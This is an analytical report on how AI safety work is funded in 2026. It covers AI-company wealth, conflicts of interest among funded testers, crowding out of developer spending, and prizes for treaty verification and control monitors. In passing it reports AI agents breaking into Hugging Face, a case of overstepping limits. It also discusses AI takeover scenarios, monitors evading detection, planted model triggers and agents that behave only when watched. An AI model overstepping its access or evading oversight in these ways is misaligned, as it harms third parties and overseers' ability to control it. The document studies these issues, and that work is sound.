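Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan (2026) notes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this projection depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. The $40 billion covers AI safety, global health, animal welfare and every other cause these donors might choose.

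### The OpenAI Foundation

The non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI owns 26% of the company. Olson puts the stake at about $130 billion, which implies that OpenAI is worth about $500 billion. Investors have since valued it at well above that.

The OpenAI Foundation lists three initial programmes, on life sciences, AI resilience and civil society. AI resilience covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people, so AI safety research is only part of one programme. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who has researched training AI with human feedback, joined the foundation's board. His appointment may bring more attention to alignment, but it does not commit the foundation to funding it.

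The foundation planned to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026. By the middle of the year it had announced about $130 million in grants. A few large grants late in the year could close the gap, so the mid-year total is not evidence that the foundation will miss its target. But estimates of philanthropy's share should start from the grants, because money that is only planned, or held in the $130 billion stake, has not yet paid for any work.

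### Why the money may arrive slowly

Few people do the work of finding AI safety projects worth funding. *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years. It says a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. A recruiter has reason to make a job sound important, but Coefficient also says staff time is the main limit on its growth.

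If each grantmaker handles $30 million a year, spending $760 million a year would take about 25 grantmakers. The foundation has responded by making larger grants and deciding faster. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that would encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

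Speed helps new organisations hire people while the work is still useful. It also means that a few people make decisions affecting much of the field, and a mistake they share could misdirect hundreds of millions of dollars. More donors would reduce this danger only if they did not all rely on the same few advisers.

### Philanthropy or industry money?

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund looks like industry money. The company owns the fund outright and, as of October, had not yet explained how it would govern it. Grants from the fund should count as industry funding, just as a drug company's grants would in a count of neglected-disease spending.

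An employee's matched donation is harder to classify. The employee's own shares are ordinary philanthropy, because the employee earned them and could have kept them. The company's matching shares are a corporate gift, though the employee chooses who gets them. When a long-serving employee gives shares that the company matches, three-quarters of the total donation comes from the company. Reporting the two parts separately would avoid the problem, but a charity that receives them together may not be able to tell them apart.

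The source of philanthropic money matters because AI fortunes rise and fall with AI shares. *Anthropic ger bort fem procent*, in Dagens PS, reports that the Public Benefit Fund's 5% stake would have been worth $48 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. By the flotation, the same 5% was worth about $75 billion. A donor who had planned a ten-year programme in May could afford a much larger one in November, but a fall in share prices could also force a donor to plan a smaller one.

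One argument for this connection is that if AI becomes more powerful and profitable, the danger may grow, but so will the money available to reduce it. A foundation with its savings in government bonds would not get this extra money. The argument depends on danger and profits rising together, so it fails after a disaster that makes customers and investors abandon AI companies. Investigators and researchers would then have more to do, while donors who still held AI shares would have less to give. Developers' own safety budgets might also shrink, because they depend on sales.

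Donors can protect themselves by selling some shares and investing the money elsewhere. They can also make multi-year grants and set the cash aside at the start. Anthropic employees cannot do much of this before spring 2027. Until they can, an organisation that hires permanent staff because of their pledges is taking a risk on the share price.

Coefficient is less exposed than these donors because its founders' fortune began with Facebook. But Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson told The New York Times that he and Tuna had moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so they would not personally profit from it. The couple have not named the non-profit, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Coefficient's future giving depends on Anthropic's shares.

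### When donors pay the people who check the companies

In July 2026 OpenAI brought in two outside groups after its agents broke into Hugging Face. One was Redwood Research, whose chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped conduct the independent investigation. Stan reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Coefficient has since said that its grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years, or about $35 million a year. It had already given Redwood about $25 million between 2021 and 2023.

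So an early investor in Anthropic was the main funder of a group investigating OpenAI, Anthropic's largest competitor. A harsh report might have sent some of OpenAI's customers to Anthropic. It might also have frightened investors away from every AI company, including Anthropic, so it is unclear which findings would have benefited the funder. The case shows a possible conflict of interest but is not evidence that anybody acted on one.

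Stan argues that independent scrutiny is "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that its funding depends on the share prices of the companies under scrutiny. This is an overstatement for Redwood in 2026, because much of its funder's wealth came from elsewhere. It would fairly describe a testing group that relied on donations from Anthropic employees.

Such a group could face a serious conflict of interest even if nobody gave it instructions. Suppose it finds a dangerous fault in an Anthropic model, and publishing it lowers the company's share price by 1%. The Public Benefit Fund would lose about $800 million, more than ten times Redwood's two-year grant, and the founders would have about $1.1 billion less to give away. The group's donors would be poorer when it next applied for money, and everyone involved would know this in advance.

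Defenders of these donors can reasonably reply that someone who plans to give their shares away does not get richer when the price rises, and loses only the chance to fund more good causes when it falls. Donors who took up AI safety because they fear a catastrophe would also defeat their own purpose by paying for lenient tests. Even a purely selfish shareholder should want testers to find a serious fault early, because a disaster would cost far more than an embarrassing report.

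That reply is more persuasive about finding faults than about publishing them. A shareholder benefits if the testers quietly tell the developer, which can then repair the model without alarming customers. The public learns nothing, as with the assessments that CAISI may not publish. Publishing findings therefore requires funders who will accept a fall in the share price, as well as funders who want safer models.

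Donors can also act at arm's length by giving up control over their money. Moving shares to a non-profit removes the donor's personal profit, but the non-profit still has more to give away if the share price rises. Selling the shares removes that incentive too. A grant fixed for several years lets the recipient publish bad news without immediately losing its income, and having several unrelated donors makes it less dependent on any one of them. Donor-advised funds, which Anthropic employees can use, provide less independence than their legal form suggests, because donors give the money away but still recommend who receives it.

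The Public Benefit Fund cannot easily act independently of Anthropic, which owns it. If the fund paid a group to test Anthropic's models, that would be much like a developer hiring its own auditor. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar problem with tests of OpenAI's models, since it owns a quarter of the company and appoints its board. Either could instead pay into a pool run by independent trustees.

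Financial rules also don't cover personal ties. According to Olson, Anthropic's founders and some of its employees have close links to effective altruism, and Coefficient has long funded that movement. A tester may hesitate to criticise friends or a possible future employer even when no money is at stake. Coefficient is also encouraging people who now work at AI companies to start safety projects, and they will bring loyalty to their former colleagues as well as expertise.

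An official who relies on a tester's report should therefore ask how much of the tester's income comes from shareholders in the company it tested. An equally important question is whether the tester can publish its findings without permission from its donors or that company.

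## Deciding which work philanthropy should still pay for

A grant to an excellent, independent team can still achieve little if someone else would have paid for the same work. A funder has to judge whether and when someone else would pay, and whether the resulting work would be as good.

### What a grant adds

The figures in this example are illustrative. A foundation has $10 million and two possible projects. Each would produce a method that prevents the same amount of harm every year until it goes out of date ten years from now. If the foundation doesn't fund the first project, there is an 80% chance that a developer will fund it a year later. There is only a 10% chance that anyone else will fund the second project a year later if the foundation doesn't.

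If another payer would have come forward, the grant gains one extra year of the method's use. If nobody would have, it gains all ten. The expected gains are

first project: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 years

second project: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.1 years.

So the first grant most likely only makes the work happen sooner, while the second most likely funds work that wouldn't otherwise happen. The first project would be the better choice only if its method prevented more than 3.25 times as much harm a year as the second's.

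Most of the first project's 2.8 years come from the 20% chance that the developer would never pay. If that chance were 5%, the expected gain would fall to 1.45 years, so it is worth asking a developer's safety staff what they already plan to do. Timing matters more when methods become outdated quickly. If both methods were useful for only two years, the expected gains would be 1.2 and 1.9 years, and the choice between them would be much closer.

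Another assumption in the example is that the developer would share its method. Suppose it would instead keep the method secret, preventing only a third of the harm. The grant then gains the equivalent of seven years' use instead of one, even if the developer would have paid for the work. This raises the first project's expected gain to 7.6 years, almost as much as the second's.

### Whether developers' spending settles at a fixed level

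A September 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, argues that grants for commercially useful safety work achieve roughly nothing. The author assumes that a developer pays for safety until another dollar spent on it would earn the company no more than another dollar spent on making its models more capable. In the post's worked model, if donors pay for $50 million of the safety work a developer wanted, the developer spends $50 million less on safety. The author expects most of that money to go into making models more capable.

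Until recently, developers had little commercial reason to do work relevant to catastrophes, so the author does not conclude that most past grants were wasted. The Hugging Face break-in gave developers more reason to do this work, so the author now warns donors against funding work that a developer might produce within a few months.

The argument is weaker for research that makes safety cheaper. In the worked model, suppose a foundation pays for a discovery that halves k, the cost of each step in reducing risk, from $1 billion to $500 million. The developer cuts its own spending from $2.08 billion to $1.39 billion, but the remaining chance of disaster falls by half, from 0.125% to 0.0625%, because each dollar now pays for twice as many steps.

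Better evidence about different risks can also help a developer make better trade-offs between them, as Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* notes. It adds that a more powerful developer may spend more on safety if each further gain in capability is worth less to it. Some of the $50 million might therefore come back as safety work, though probably not much, because rivals soon acquire one another's advances.

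A funder might apply this reasoning to Sampura Research, a new non-profit. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* reports that Sampura has raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged. It plans to build a "judge" that combines an AI system with human reviewers to help companies keep their models from exploiting vulnerabilities. Since July, developers have had strong reasons to build such a tool themselves. But Sampura also plans a public leaderboard comparing its judge with human reviewers and with AI-only judges built on models such as GPT and Gemini. Competing companies are less likely to publish that comparison, so a donor could pay for the leaderboard and leave developers to pay for the tool.

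### Whether preventing failures could backfire

The post's more disputed argument is about public awareness of risk. Visible failures alarm companies, governments and voters, who then put more effort into safety. That effort reduces visible failures, so awareness fades and effort falls again, a cycle the author compares to a thermostat. Because people respond only to the failures they see, effort can settle at a level that looks adequate while the models' worst faults remain hidden.

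On this account, a donor who prevents visible failures achieves little, since more failures would have led others to spend more. The author also suggests that preventing them may be slightly harmful. AI systems might one day be able to seize power, and a large but containable failure before then could persuade governments to sign a treaty.

The advice depends on how capable the systems are. The author would prefer companies not to use AI control (methods that keep an untrustworthy model from doing damage) while systems couldn't take over even without special precautions. Control becomes essential once it is all that prevents a takeover. When systems can defeat control too, only alignment will help.

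The author calls this a simplified model and concedes that small early failures might prompt the safety work that prevents a large one. The author also does not know when control will become essential, and says it could be soon. This uncertainty is a serious objection to the advice, because a company that introduces control too late could lose everything, and would be using methods it had never practised, whereas the loss from introducing it too early is a public warning.

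A failure also hurts people and organizations, such as Hugging Face, that never agreed to serve as a warning. Testers can publish evidence from a simulation without harming anyone. The author accepts that such evidence raises awareness, but worries that developers will use it to fix faults before the public notices them.

It is also unclear whether a worse failure would produce a treaty. In September 2026 the lead sponsors of three state AI laws called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), but they already supported regulation. The federal government responded to the incidents with a voluntary accord and a task force for keeping the American lead.

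Safety effort can also outlast the alarm that started it. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865 and killed someone, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes this association as the origin of TÜV, the German inspection system, which now also covers vehicles. The explosion prompted action, as the author would expect, but the inspections became permanent.

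A donor can therefore take crowding out seriously without treating failures as useful. The author recommends paying for political advocacy and treaty verification, which developers would not fund and which do not hide failures. Companies might respond to advocacy by lobbying more, but the author replies that this would at least cost them money, and that the public distrusts them.

### Reasons to pay for work that companies already do

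Even when a developer would pay for safety work, it may not do that work as well as outside researchers would. ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* argues that developers may play down risks that threaten their sales, and that outside researchers can criticise them more freely. It adds that developers prefer research that suits their strengths, such as work on large models, and neglect theory and the training of newcomers. Developers later adopted some methods that began outside their companies. ARM Fund finances independent researchers, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Its list of neglected subjects also dates from when the developers' $10 million joint fund was new.

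These reasons favour some projects much more than others. An outside test of a developer's claims is worth having even if the developer has run the same test. A second team that improves an agent's everyday obedience adds little unless it publishes a method that the developer would have kept secret. Outsiders may also do worse work than the developer if they can't study its best models.

A grant alone can't always make an evaluation independent. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot evaluation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that used attestation, in which a computer produces a signed report of what it ran. Attestation added less than 5% to the computing, and most of the expense was in legal agreements and code review. But Google's own services signed and verified the report, so outsiders still had to trust Google, and the collaboration published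 its method without the model's score. A donor could pay for the lawyers and reviewers, but should first ask Google to let someone else verify the report and to allow publication of the score.

Governments sometimes pay for different methods. In September 2026 LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, received C$300 million from Canada and Germany, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system to monitor and restrain agents. Delaney and colleagues had expected attempts to build AI that is safer from the start to progress slowly without outside money, which in this case came from taxpayers. A less famous team should not count on similar funding, especially as Canada's AI minister also presented the grant as an investment in the country's own AI capacity. LawZero says it is a non-profit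 to keep market and government pressures from compromising its work, but two governments now provide much of its money.

Britain's Alignment Project also pays for outside research. Its funding has grown to over £27 million for some 60 projects, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In announcing its contribution, OpenAI said that safe AI "cannot be achieved by any single organisation" (Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026)). But UK AISI says in *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. A donor's money would be better spent keeping good teams together until the next public programme than competing with the current one.

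### Choosing between grants and prizes

Most philanthropic money for AI safety is push funding. In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney suggests using more pull funding, such as prizes. A prize works best when the funder knows what it wants but not who can deliver it, and can easily check whether an entry succeeds.

Suppose a funder offers a prize for a device that can verify a treaty. Four teams could each spend $5 million trying to build one, and each thinks it has a one-in-four chance of winning, so a team will enter only if the prize is at least $20 million. A funder that knew which team would succeed could instead give that team a $5 million grant. Without that knowledge, grants to all four would cost $20 million even if every device failed, while the prize would cost nothing in that case.

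A small non-profit may not be able to find $5 million in advance, so a funder may need to combine a prize with smaller grants. Prizes also discourage teams from sharing early results, so several teams may solve the same problem separately. Delaney suggests paying smaller prizes for partial results that the winners publish.

He also sees an advantage in prizes for donors who own AI shares. If the shares double in a year, a donor can cover a prize due then with shares worth half as much today. A reader objected that entrants who could earn the same return would want a prize twice as large, which would cancel the gain. Independent judging is a stronger reason for such donors to use prizes, because it can reduce, though not remove, the conflicts of interest that come with their money.

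An advance market commitment demands more of the funder than a prize. The funder has to specify the product, find someone to test it, set the quantity and price, and convince manufacturers that the money will still be there years later. The pneumococcal commitment worked with a product that was nearly finished. Few other commitments have followed. The Center for Global Development attributes this to their cost, the time it takes to design them and the lack of institutions to run them.

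The Center proposes a permanent institution that would write standard contracts, hold the money and arrange the tests. The proposal's author directs the Market Shaping Accelerator, which has designed $10–12 billion of prizes and purchase commitments, none of them for AI safety. They range from $12 million for water sensors to several billion dollars for a Covid-19 vaccine that works against all variants.

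### Choosing a target that entrants cannot game

Delaney thinks that verifying how data centres use their chips is the most promising subject for a prize, because engineers can describe what they need in detail. The AI Futures Project, for example, proposes modifying data centres so that they can run finished models but not train new ones. A funder could promise to buy a set number of the devices this requires, or offer a prize for a working prototype that meets cost and quality requirements.

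The test would have to include determined attempts to cheat, because a device might block training under normal conditions but fail once a government's engineers opened the case. The funder should therefore pay a separate team to try to defeat each entry, and withhold the prize if that team succeeds. A prize for a prototype seems safer than a large purchase while no country has agreed to install the devices.

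A prize for AI control is harder to specify. Delaney suggests one for a weak model that detects harmful actions by a stronger model, with a minimum reliability and a limit on computing. If the rules counted only the harmful actions caught, a model that raised an alarm at every action would win. Suppose a better entry catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, then in a million actions it raises 99 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. The rules would need to set a very low limit on false alarms and require testing on attacks that the entrants had never seen.

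Parts of interpretability may suit prizes too. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran a $50,000 contest to find a trigger they had hidden in a model. They knew the answer, so judging was easy. But a method that finds a planted trigger may miss a fault that arose by accident, and interpretability changes so quickly that a target can be out of date within a year.

Delaney doubts that anyone can write a precise test of whether alignment has been solved or whether policy research is good. A panel of experts could judge the entries, but entrants might then learn to please the panel. Ordinary grants are better for these subjects.

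### Prizes that funders have offered

The safety prizes paid out so far have been small. An early contest, described in *AI alignment prize winners and next round*, attracted over 40 entries in two months and paid $15,000 to six winners. SafeBench, a competition for new safety benchmarks, attracted nearly 100 entries and awarded $250,000 to eight winners, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. The judges considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy it was to measure.

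In 2026 another fund began rewarding research on corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to accept correction. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) announced $48,000 in prizes in September, after $27,000 in July, and hopes to award over $60,000 in December. These prizes reward finished work, so they can lead to new research only if researchers expect more prizes. Harms wants to make them regular and predictable, but admits that the current awards reflect one person's judgement.

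In October, the charity SFC announced a much larger prize of $5–20 million for a non-government body that gets leading developers to help inspect one another before deployment. An independent auditor would lead each inspection and hire a rival developer as a contractor to supply experts, computing power and AI systems, according to a Chinese news report, *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (杨, 2026). Jaan Tallinn will give at least $5 million, and up to $5 million more if other donors contribute twice that amount.

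This prize could pay for independent testing that no single developer would organise. Checking that an inspection was thorough is harder than checking that it took place. Two developers might inspect each other leniently, each hoping for the same treatment in return. Judges could guard against this by hiding known faults in a test system and counting how many the inspectors find.

A large prize does not guarantee good entries. A reader of the forum version of *AI safety prizes* (2026) argued that organisers underestimate the work of finding entrants and giving them quick feedback. He thought a blog's book-review contest had found more talent than some Open Philanthropy prizes that paid far more.

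### Verdicts on the three pieces of work

A donor should let developers handle the everyday work of training agents to stay within their instructions. Grants are better spent on public comparisons and on research into agents that behave only while someone is watching.

In testing, a grant can help create the conditions for someone else to pay for the work later. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded a non-profit called AVERI to promote independent audits (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). It has raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wants, according to AllMind AI, from donors including Coefficient Giving and the AI Underwriting Company. AVERI plans to develop standards rather than perform audits. If insurers and large customers come to require audits that meet those standards, developers will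 have to pay for them. Philanthropy may still have to support testers who publish unfavourable findings, and to make up for governments that lose interest. Founders Pledge, which has backed three grants for evaluation capacity, warns that political support for Britain's institute has weakened.

Researchers are now working on verification. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss methods such as sensors and rerunning parts of a computation to check what a developer reported. Anthropic has also promised that its research institute will help build systems for verifying a slowdown. *Akash's Shortform* quotes the promise but gives no budget. If Anthropic does spend money on this, it would be an exception to the worked model's prediction. But governments may not trust a system designed by a company it would monitor, and a donor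 can fund a design that no developer controls.

| Work | Likely payer | Reason | Sign that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training agents to stay within their instructions | Developers | Customers lose money when an agent oversteps, and developers already pay to prevent it | Developers cut this work while their sales grow, or outside tests keep finding serious faults that they missed |
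| Independent testing before release | Developers and governments for most tests, philanthropy for testers who publish | Developers can pay but may prefer lenient or private tests, and governments may withhold results | A regulator assigns the testers, pays them from a charge on all developers and publishes their findings |
| Treaty verification | Philanthropy, until a government takes over | Governments are the natural customers but have little reason to buy before there is a treaty | A government sets aside money for prototypes, or starts negotiations that require them |
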